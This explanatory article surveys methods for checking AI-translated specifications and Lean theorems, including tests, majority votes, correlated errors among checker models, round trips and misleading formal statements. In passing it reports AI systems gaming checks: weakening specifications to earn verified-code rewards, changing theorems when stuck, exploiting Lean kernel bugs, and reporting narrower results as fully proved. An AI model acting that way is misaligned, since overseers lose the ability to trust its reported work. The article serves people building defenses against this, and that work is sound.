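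An older method shows more exactly what examples can and can't establish. Attie, Zaraket and colleagues (2013), in *Specification Construction Using Behaviors, Equivalences, and SMT Solvers*, build a specification from a vocabulary of basic conditions and the user's yes-or-no answers about particular inputs and outputs. They use sorting as an example. Suppose the vocabulary contains two conditions, "the output is in order" and "the output has the same elements as the input". Each is either true or false, so there are four kinds of case, and one question about each is enough. For the input [3,1,2] the questions could be:

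| Output | In order? | Same elements? | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | yes | yes | accept |
| [3,1,2] | no | yes | reject |
| [1,2,9] | yes | no | reject |
| [9,2,1] | no | no | reject |

Four correct answers determine the specification for all of the infinitely many possible lists. But if the vocabulary contains only "in order", [1,2,3] and [1,2,9] count as the same kind of case. The method might show the user only the first, and the resulting specification would also accept the second. The user's answers can't fix this, because the vocabulary can't express the difference between the two lists.

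Attie and colleagues can detect when a vocabulary is too limited and extend it, but the user must state formally which cases count as equivalent. Like De Millo and colleagues, they accept that the first step into formal language must be informal. In PICK, a model takes that step by writing the candidates, and the user's answers only select among them.

### When the differences cannot be computed

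For regular expressions and linear temporal logic, an algorithm can determine whether two candidates differ and, if they do, produce an example that shows the difference. PICK does this for access rules by limiting how many people and documents it considers. No algorithm can do this for all Python programs, so TiCoder relies on the tests the model happens to write and can miss any difference that none of them reveals.

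SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has the same problem. No algorithm can always determine whether the results of one query contain those of another. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes APEL, a system that avoids this problem by comparing candidate queries on particular inputs. By judging example outputs, university students chose between SQL queries more accurately than the program that had generated them. But examples show only what a query computes, so they can't help people choose between a fast query and a slow one that gives the same answer.

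A method that compares candidate programs on a fixed set of inputs can also stop asking questions too early. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on 157 tasks, such as rearranging tables and editing photographs. The intended program was always among the candidates, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. The methods still missed the intended program in about 25% of the tasks with tables and other structured data, and in about 15% of those with images. Most failures happened because the remaining programs gave the same outputs on every input in the set but different outputs on other inputs.

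### When the examples are hard to judge

A complicated specification can sometimes be checked with simple examples. A request to read a document involves one person, one action and one document, even if many pages of rules determine the outcome. A long pattern for dates still matches only short strings. In the temporal-logic experiment, traces of two or three steps could distinguish some of the longer formulas.

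In other settings, judging an example takes a lot of work. If a query totals a year of sales, nobody can tell whether the result is right without adding up the sales. Prasad and colleagues left SQL out of PICK partly for this reason, noting that APEL's participants had struggled with such calculations even on small databases.

Barnaby and colleagues measured how often people get examples wrong. They asked 18 computer science students to supply the right output for particular inputs, for instance by marking which faces in a photograph a program should blur. The students were right 64.1% of the time. On tasks with photographs, they often misidentified people or overlooked them.

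The researchers' own system, Socrates, instead uses multiple-choice questions about a described situation. Suppose Alice wants to blur every face except her own, and she is the only person smiling in her one example. She might then read a description of a photograph in which someone else is also smiling, and choose who should stay visible. The students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly. Socrates also found the intended program in all 157 tasks when a simulated user answered, because it searches for conditions under which the candidates differ rather than relying on a fixed set of inputs.

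However, the questions start out as logical formulas, which a language model puts into words without any formal check. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk of a wrong wording negligible because the formulas use a small, fixed vocabulary. But the user can't verify the wording, as with back-translation. Showing the user a concrete string or list avoids this problem.

Descriptions of real hardware make the method harder to use in several ways. In *Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel (2024) worked on a widely used protocol for passing data between the parts of a chip. From a 643-word description of the component that decides which part goes next, GPT-4 produced more than 100,000 distinct formulas. The number is so large because the choices multiply, so three readings for each of 18 phrases would give 3^18 combinations, or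 about 387 million. Many of the formulas may mean the same thing, but four candidates drawn from them would be unlikely to include a right one.

In principle, people's mistakes are a bigger obstacle than the number of candidates. If every question divided the remaining candidates in half, 30 answers would be enough to choose among a billion. But a person who judged each case correctly 95% of the time would get all 30 right only about 21% of the time. Mendoza and colleagues also point out that traces of a complex formula are hard for people to analyse.

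Their own tool, SynthTL, divides the description into small parts and has an engineer check the formula for each part separately. The engineer must be able to read temporal logic, and for this component had to inspect 117 items and correct 37 of them. SynthTL also tests the combined formulas automatically against a hardware design and discards those that the design violates, which saves the engineer some work.

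## Checking the translation without asking the person

When SynthTL discards formulas that an existing hardware design violates, the person doesn't have to answer any questions, but the result is only as good as the design. Other automatic checks also save the person's time by comparing the translation with something else, such as a set of tests, a second translation or an existing program. Their results are likewise only as good as what they compare it with.

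### Scoring a specification with tests

If somebody has recorded the right outputs for a few inputs, a program can score a specification before any code exists. Lahiri's 2024 paper defines two measures for this. T is a set of pairs (i, o), where o is a right output for the input i, and T′ contains the same inputs with altered outputs o′. For a specification φ:

```
accepts right outputs:  φ(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T
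rejection score:        (pairs in T′ for which φ(i, o′) is false) / (all pairs in T′)
```

The first measure detects specifications that are too strict, and the second detects those that are too loose. Both measures are needed. The specification `true` accepts every correct output but has a rejection score of 0, while a specification that nothing can satisfy rejects every altered output but also every correct one.

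Lahiri's tool altered each output in up to five ways, such as by dropping an element from a list or adding or subtracting a small random number. It then had Dafny's verifier try to prove that the specification allowed each altered output for its input. The verifier may fail to find a proof even when one exists, but Lahiri argues that this is unlikely when it has just proved the same specification for the right output. GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two lists had a rejection score of 0.6, partly because it accepts [4] where the answer is [4,5]. With a few exceptions, specifications that reviewers had labeled "strong" scored above 0.66, and those labeled "weak" scored below it.

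Some of the exceptions were labeling errors. Besides the specifications for common elements and for the largest difference, reviewers had wrongly labeled as "strong" one for removing the elements of one list from another. It requires only that every element of the result be in the first list and not in the second, so an empty result always passes. Three other "strong" specifications failed on the supposedly right outputs because of mistakes in the tests. For example, whoever copied the tests into Dafny had entered the cube of 5 as 25. (Lahiri's 2026 article counts two such cases and calls the specifications inconsistent.) Tests are also a translation of what somebody wants, and people make mistakes in writing them.

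The rejection score depends heavily on which alterations the tool makes. The specification for the largest difference accepts any result that is too high and rejects any that is too low. It should score about 0.5 if the tool raises and lowers numbers equally often, but it would score 1 if the tool only lowered them. In his 2026 article, Lahiri therefore wants alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make.

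Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, found such mistakes on Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors try to break one another's programs with awkward inputs. Their collection has 581 tasks, with an average of 158 cases per task that a specification should accept and 76 that it should reject, including invalid inputs. In a simple example, the task is to find the first position of 20 in the list [10,20,20,20,30]. The answer is 1, counting from zero. A specification that only requires the number at the reported position to be 20 accepts this answer, but a test can reveal the error by showing that it also accepts 3.

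| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

All three models now have successors, but the gap between the columns shows how much a test set with only right answers can make a specification look better than it is. GPT-5.3-Codex often solved problems that it had specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues had Python attempts for 187 of these problems, and the model had solved 153. So a model's success at writing a program is poor evidence that it can state what the program should do.

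They also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications by reading them. It caught about 74% of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong and approved the other 49.

A system can also check a specification by trying to write a trivial program that meets it. Amster describes one system, AlphaVerus, that does this because a model rewarded for verified code may otherwise learn to weaken the specification. In the common-elements example, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. This check needs no recorded outputs, but something still has to recognize that the program is useless.

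### Majority votes and shared mistakes

People seldom have tests for a new request. The easiest substitute is to have a model translate the request many times, use a solver to group the formulas that mean the same thing, and keep the largest group. This works if the correct translations agree and the wrong ones differ from one another.

Dai and colleagues show that a vote can choose a wrong translation when several translations share a mistake. Their example is HumanEval task 135, where the program must find the last number in a list that is smaller than the one before it, or return -1 if there is none. They drew 30 translations from Qwen3.6-Flash, a small and fast model. Only five were right, while eight wrongly allowed -1 even when the list has such a number, so the vote chose the wrong formula.

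Drawing more translations makes this worse, because a larger vote more reliably picks the model's most common reading, even when that reading is wrong. If the model's true rates are 8 in 30 for the wrong formula and 5 in 30 for the right one, the right one has about a 16% chance of getting more votes in a sample of 30 and about a 0.3% chance in a sample of 300.

Votes from different models would help if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, since one wrong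 option is often more plausible than the others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

The harm from shared mistakes depends on two things, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate with a formula. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

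```
p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

If two checkers each accept 10% of wrong translations and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family in one of their tests, which used simple true-or-false claims and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. For pairs from different families the correlation was 0.26, which would reduce the 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate while the correlation stayed at 0.36 would reduce it more, to 2.0%.

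Their measurements fit this arithmetic. Pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Checking a doubtful translation with another company's model is therefore a weak precaution unless that model is also more accurate.

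Some shared mistakes can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept the claim that 61 is less than 72 and also the claim that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent, and without an answer key nothing distinguishes them from two models that are right.

### Translating into two different languages

Dai and colleagues try to make one model's mistakes less alike by changing the language it writes in. For each task, their method works as follows:

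1. The model writes ten translations in ordinary logic. Some may be wrong.
2. A program cuts these formulas into pieces and builds two small formal languages from the pieces. Each language can express all ten formulas, but the pieces fit together in a different shape.
3. The model translates the request ten times in each language.
4. A solver compares the results. The method accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

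The common wrong formula for task 135 amounts to "the result is -1, or there is a drop at the result and no later drop". One language might have a ready-made piece for "there is a drop at the result, and …", while the other supplies the drop and the "and" separately. The model can express the same things in both languages, but it can't reuse the same arrangement of pieces. If a mistake came with a familiar arrangement, the model is less likely to repeat it when it has to work out a new one. A correct translation doesn't depend on the arrangement, so it should appear in both languages. On task 135, the method accepted the right formula.

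A simpler design would divide the ten formulas at random and build one language from each half. On task 135, one of these languages produced no correct translations, and the common mistake appeared in both. Across all tasks, the share of accepted specifications that were correct was 15% lower, in relative terms, than with the full method.

The tests covered HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more test cases, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. Dai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and ran Qwen3.6-Flash both with and without written reasoning. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the known correct outputs and rejected every buggy program they tried. The figures below are averages over these three settings.

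| Method | Accepted specifications that were right (HumanEval+) | Same (LiveCodeBench) | Tasks with an accepted specification (HumanEval+) | Same (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Round trip | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Two languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

Using two languages raised the share that was right by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval+ (about 5 percentage points) and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench (about 14 points), compared with the best other method in each setting. Among accepted specifications that allowed the right outputs, those from two languages caught 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+, against 92.8% for the best alternative, and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench, against 78.3%.

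The drawback is that the method accepted no specification for about 70% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 91% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Much of this was unavoidable with such small models, because the first translations included a correct one for only 39% and 13% of the tasks. The other methods accepted specifications for far more tasks than that, so many of those specifications must have been wrong, which is worse than having none for someone who intends to rely on the result.

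Even so, about four in ten of the specifications that the method accepted were wrong. There is also only modest evidence that using two new languages makes the model's mistakes differ. When two specifications for a HumanEval+ task were both wrong, they had the same meaning 25.2% of the time if the model wrote both in ordinary logic, and 21.9% of the time if it wrote one in each new language. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Both languages come from the same ten formulas, so a misreading shared by all ten can easily carry over into both. In most of the cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the ten formulas had been right.

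### Round trips

A round trip adds another step to back-translation. The machine turns the request into a formula, the formula into ordinary language, and that text into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this to 227 rules from Texas law on traffic, hunting and fishing, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

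Depending on the model and the subject, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed on the first attempt. When a rule failed, the model judged which of the three steps had gone wrong and redid that step and any later ones, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%.

Passing the check doesn't show that the first formula is correct. If the second and third steps work perfectly, the two formulas match even when the first step made a mistake. Suppose the first formula for the common elements omits the requirement to include every shared number. An accurate restatement omits it too, and so does the second formula. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect such omissions. As models become better at the last two steps, the check should miss more of the mistakes made in the first.

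Much of the rise in Claude's pass rate after repairs probably involved no improvement in the formula that people would use. Claude located the fault in the first step in only 25% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 32% for wildlife rules, and redoing a later step leaves the original formula unchanged.

One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were also faithful, so a failure was usually a false alarm. Faithful formulas were more common among those that passed, as expected, but the sample is far too small to establish a difference.

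A check can detect an omission if it compares the restatement with the original request instead of with a second formula. Amster's claimcheck does this with two models. A test of claimcheck used 3,234 pairs, each made up of a requirement and a formal text in Dafny, Lean or one of two other proof languages. Claimcheck caught 94.5% of the faulty Dafny texts and 88.4% of the faulty Lean ones. Dafny's verifier had passed all 182 of the faulty Dafny texts, because each came with a program that met it.

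A fair comparison for claimcheck is a single model that reads the requirement and the formal text together and gets the same hints about what to look for. That model caught more of the faulty Lean texts, 95.9%, but also rejected more of the faithful ones. The average of the two success rates, for catching faulty texts and accepting faithful ones, was four to six percentage points higher for claimcheck in every language. With a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of claimcheck was within a point of the single model, so the extra step may matter less as models improve.

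Amster also planted the faults artificially, and many were easy to catch, such as a theorem turned into its opposite. Amster cites an earlier study in which people labeled real mistakes in Lean statements written by models. In that study, the restatement method did worse than direct comparison (0.65 against 0.85 on a combined measure of accuracy). In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) warn that a round trip is not always a reliable guide to the first translation. Their check compares the texts clause by clause in both directions, with the surrounding program code as context.

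### Repairing one requirement at a time

Most of these checks can reject a specification without showing which part to change. VeriSpecGen, the system in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), records which requirement each test checks. A model first splits the description into small requirements. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list must not be empty, no other element may occur more often, and a particular rule decides ties. The model then writes tests for each requirement and a specification in Lean.

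In the list [1,2], both numbers occur once, so only the tie rule determines the answer. A specification without that rule accepts either number and fails the test. The record links this test to the tie rule, and the model rewrites only that clause. Once every test passes, the model looks for new cases that might break the specification.

With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen raised the score on Verina, a collection of Lean tasks, from 59.0% to 86.6%. The lower score comes from a single attempt, whereas VeriSpecGen allows up to 25 rounds of repair. The extra rounds don't account for all of the gain.

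| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Model revises by its own judgment | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Model revises after failed tests | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the search for new cases | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

The smaller model got worse when it revised without being told which requirement a failure belonged to. When it was told, its score rose by more than half.

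The expected outputs for VeriSpecGen's own tests came from a program that a language model wrote from the same description. Ye and colleagues use this program only to label outputs and never copy its logic, which prevents some errors from spreading. But if the description doesn't say how to break ties, the program still has to choose a result, and the specification must match that choice to pass the tests. Repairing the specification can then add the model's guess to the formula, and the passing tests will make that guess look correct.

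### What agreement leaves out and what disagreement reveals

Each of these methods can show that a specification agrees with a text, a test set or a program. In HumanEval, the tests for "remove duplicates" expect [1,3,4], which leaves out the repeated number entirely. A specification that matches these tests is wrong for someone who wants one copy of each number, and further testing against the same answers would not reveal the error. Improving such a check makes the comparison more accurate, but it doesn't bring the text, tests or program any closer to what the person wants.

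Disagreement can be more informative. HumanEval task 154 asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't mention empty words. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Flash translate it into ordinary logic 30 times. Of the 22 usable formulas, 13 required the answer "true" for "abc" and an empty word, which matches the official solution, while a group of two required "false". A majority vote would have produced "true" without showing that the description leaves this case open.

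In one of the two specially built languages, eight of the ten translations required "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". Within each language the translations looked consistent, so only comparing the two languages revealed the gap in the description. The solver can't determine which answer the person wants, but it can supply the case on which the formulas differ. The person then answers one question about "abc" and an empty word, as in the methods that ask people to judge examples, without having to read either formula.

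Task 154 is a single case that the researchers came across while reading their results, and disagreement often has more mundane causes. Amrollahi and colleagues found 26 rules that none of their repair methods could bring into agreement. Some had nested "and" and "or" conditions that the two formulas grouped differently, which may reflect a real ambiguity in the law. In others, the fixed vocabulary lacked a word that the rule needed. Dai and colleagues' method failed 216 times. In 17.6% of those failures, the solver left at least one comparison unresolved, mostly because it ran out of time. The solver had proved that every pair of formulas differed in only 13.9% of the failures. A tool that questioned the person after every failed match would mostly be asking about technical problems, so it should ask only when it has a concrete case to show.

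## Theorems whose formal statements are written by AI

Mathematicians now routinely use machines to translate their work into formal language. Once the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof, any remaining mistake is most likely in the theorem statement or the definitions behind it, and an AI may have written both.

### How a true theorem can mislead

When Lean subtracts 3 from 2 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result is 0, because there is no natural number −1 to return. Lean accepts this line:

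```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by decide
```

The convention is well known, but it changes what a familiar formula means. For natural numbers in Lean, a − b = 0 means that a is no larger than b, whereas in school algebra it means that a equals b.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this to build a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In simplified form, the two statements are:

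```
Goldbach:  for every even n ≥ 6 there are odd primes p, q with  p + q = n
variant:   for every even n ≥ 6 there are odd primes p, q with  (p + q) - n = 0
```

Choosing 3 for both p and q every time proves the variant. For n = 20, p + q is 6, and Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0, so the condition holds. Karazoupis also tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6. All six kernel checks in the experiment correctly accepted the proof, since the variant is true.

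A translation can also go wrong in the other direction. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and the Xena Project, a blog about Lean that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard runs, gives an example of how to misstate it. Slightly adapted, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This definition compiles, but the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would find the mistake, since no proof exists. The Goldbach variant is far easier to prove than the real conjecture, so its mistake goes unnoticed, like those in loose specifications for programs.

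### Proofs too long to read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with new mathematical results, and about 45% of them had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The models worked for an average of three hours on each result, as the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

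Individual mathematicians can now do this too. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes translating his own 145-page paper, including the proofs, into 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours. A well-known theorem about fluid flow took about 48 hours and 414,000 lines. For comparison, Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, has about 2.5 million lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million, and one recent project has more than 50 million, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

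Nobody will read proofs of that size, but nobody needs to if the statement is right. Armstrong's agents write the most important statements first and then "freeze" them, so that an agent stuck on a proof cannot make its task easier by changing the theorem. Freezing also preserves any mistake in the statement, so somebody has to read it before the agents start on the proof.

### What to ask about AI-written Lean code

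Xena sets out four questions that people should ask about a collection of Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it, before they call a theorem correct because Lean checked it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Kernel bugs are a real concern. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a clear report.

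Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, con-leche's creator, describes how mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

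Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean code that compiles may still not prove its main theorem, for example because it relies on an extra axiom or on `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the tool comparator, which checks a proof against a statement that the user supplies and trusts.

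Machines can do all of this, but a reader has to compare the Lean statement with the informal one. The AI-written website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* checked 26 of its own Lean files against Xena's questions. After the site repaired two files that no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, six kernels accepted all 26. AI agents then compared the site's descriptions of the files with the code and found 13 descriptions that claimed more than the files prove. Kernels could not have found any of these, and a human reader might have found a different number.

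By 12 November 2026, mathematicians had not yet gone through all four questions for many of the OpenAI papers. Xena had no reason to expect failures, and anyone could do the work. But for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the Lean code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis also omits the main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but many people who hear that a paper "comes with Lean code" will assume that it does.

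### Learning to read Lean without writing it

In a guide for mathematicians from November 2026, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, recommend learning to read Lean statements. This takes much less time than learning to write proofs, which language models can now do. One of their examples, with a shorter name, is:

```
theorem means (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
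    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2
```

The brackets introduce two real numbers, a and b, and assume that neither is negative. The conclusion comes after the last colon. Readers have to check the assumptions as carefully as the conclusion, because an extra assumption can make the theorem vacuous. If a translation also assumed `b < 0`, no values of a and b would satisfy all the assumptions, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion.

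To practise, Liehr and colleagues played a game in which a language model translated a theorem twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and they had to find the error. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that after about ten hours of class time he could confidently check that Lean versions of his own papers were correct, although he was probably the worst student on the course. More than a dozen people in his field have since verified papers in Lean.

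This is encouraging, but Taylor describes his confidence, not his accuracy. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people familiar with formal methods were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Someone could measure a catch rate by keeping score in the game.

There are still good reasons to expect mathematicians to do better than the participants in that experiment. They have advantages that someone who asks a machine for a program to sort out their mailing list doesn't. A mathematician who checks a translation of their own theorem knows exactly what it should say, and has usually spent months thinking about the cases in which it could fail. The statement is often a few lines long and uses definitions from Mathlib, which human experts have reviewed. Other people also know what the theorem means, so they can spot mistakes too.

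Expert readers have caught large failures. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who looked at the code. Meta had reported that 56% of one book's target statements were in Lean, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

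### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

A short statement loses its advantage when its terms have long definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the concepts the statement needs.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists every one of them. The company Axiom has proved it in Lean. The statement is short, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Human organizers decide what goes into Tau Ceti, but they don't aim for the careful curation of Mathlib. About 5,600 of the imported lines contain definitions that matter to the statement, including those of the sporadic groups, the few exceptions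 that fit no general pattern. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning works for some mistakes, though it sounds circular. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. But the proof would not reveal a faulty definition that added a surplus group to the list. Every finite simple group would still be on it, so the theorem would be true but weaker than mathematicians think. A definition of "simple group" that left some groups out would have a similar effect. To find such mistakes, people still have to read the definitions or test them on groups whose properties they already know.

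### What exactly did Lean check?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a solution can "blow up", meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. OpenAI released a Lean proof along with the written one, as Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. People who hear that "the proof is checked in Lean" could take it to mean any of these:

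- Lean has accepted a proof of the formal theorem.
- The formal theorem states what mathematicians wanted to know.
- Lean has checked the argument in the written paper.

The Lean proof exists, and in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that the result is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

It is less clear whether the proof answers the intended question. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that it seems eligible for the problem's million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Experts wrote the official problem with great care, long before any machine translated it, but the dispute is about whether their wording matches what mathematicians wanted to know. A perfect translation into Lean would not settle that.

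Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean did not check the written argument. Their first, simple example is a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the original expression equals 1, but the factored one equals −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true, but the submitted argument is still wrong.

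They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the written paper bounds the derivatives of one function using bounds on the derivatives of another function, F. To bound derivatives up to order m, the written lemma needs bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, but the closest Lean theorem needs them up to order m + 5. The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same kind of conclusion. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, but the Lean proof needs one more derivative because it uses terms that shrink faster.

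Their other example is a bound involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean version contains an extra quantity that depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and it reaches the bound by a different method.

Neither difference undermines the main result, because the Lean proof is complete with its own versions of both steps. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they show that the Lean code doesn't verify every step of the paper, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 as written or learn a method from the paper. Other proofs have the same problem. Avigad and colleagues write that many of the written and formal versions in OpenAI's October release diverge, sometimes significantly.

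An AI may depart from the text because it has to produce a proof Lean will accept, and any valid proof is enough. If the text contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from the text.

A system can instead check the written argument itself. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) uses AI agents that follow a paper's own proof step by step and compare each statement with the paper before trying to prove it. Wang tested the system on three published statistics papers, using the versions that preceded their public corrections. In all three, it found the error at the step named in the correction. The same language model with Lean but without this procedure reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower ones. Three papers are a small test, but the results suggest that whether a system checks a written argument depends mostly on whether it is designed to.

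### A theorem about the limits of translation

Bastounis and colleagues also doubt that any machine could translate with full reliability. They prove a theorem that they summarize informally as showing that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

Bastounis and colleagues start their argument from a definition that may fail to define anything. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x and y. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity holds for any number, but r does not exist. The equation always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so there is no N from which to define r. Bastounis and colleagues say a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage.

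Lean doesn't enforce this. Its standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean then accepts a proof about a number that the textbook's definition leaves undefined.

For x + y − n = 0, the problem is obvious after a moment's thought. For equations with nine or more unknowns besides n, no general method can detect it:

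1. Equations of this kind can imitate computer programs. For any program, there is an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program, started with n as its input, eventually stops. This follows from work on a famous question that David Hilbert asked in 1900.
2. For such an equation, N exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs forever.
3. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops.
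4. Even an imaginary device that answered all such questions would not be enough. It could confirm that the program stops on one input after another, but there are infinitely many inputs, and the next might be the one on which it runs forever.

Bastounis and colleagues then construct more complicated definitions, which alternate between "for every number" and "there is a number". Each added alternation would require a more powerful imaginary device, and no device in the sequence can handle all the definitions. This is precisely what "harder than any computational problem" means.

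The theorem applies only to a translator that correctly gives either a faithful translation or a refusal for every definition in this infinite family, not to one that may also answer "I can't tell". Lean already allows that kind of caution through another function, `Nat.find`, which returns the smallest number with a given property only if the user supplies a proof that one exists. A translator that always used it would never invent a value for N, but it would get stuck on some valid definitions. It could also state the existence of N as an explicit assumption, which a reader could then question. Human mathematicians also have no method that settles every such case, but they still translate ordinary mathematics.

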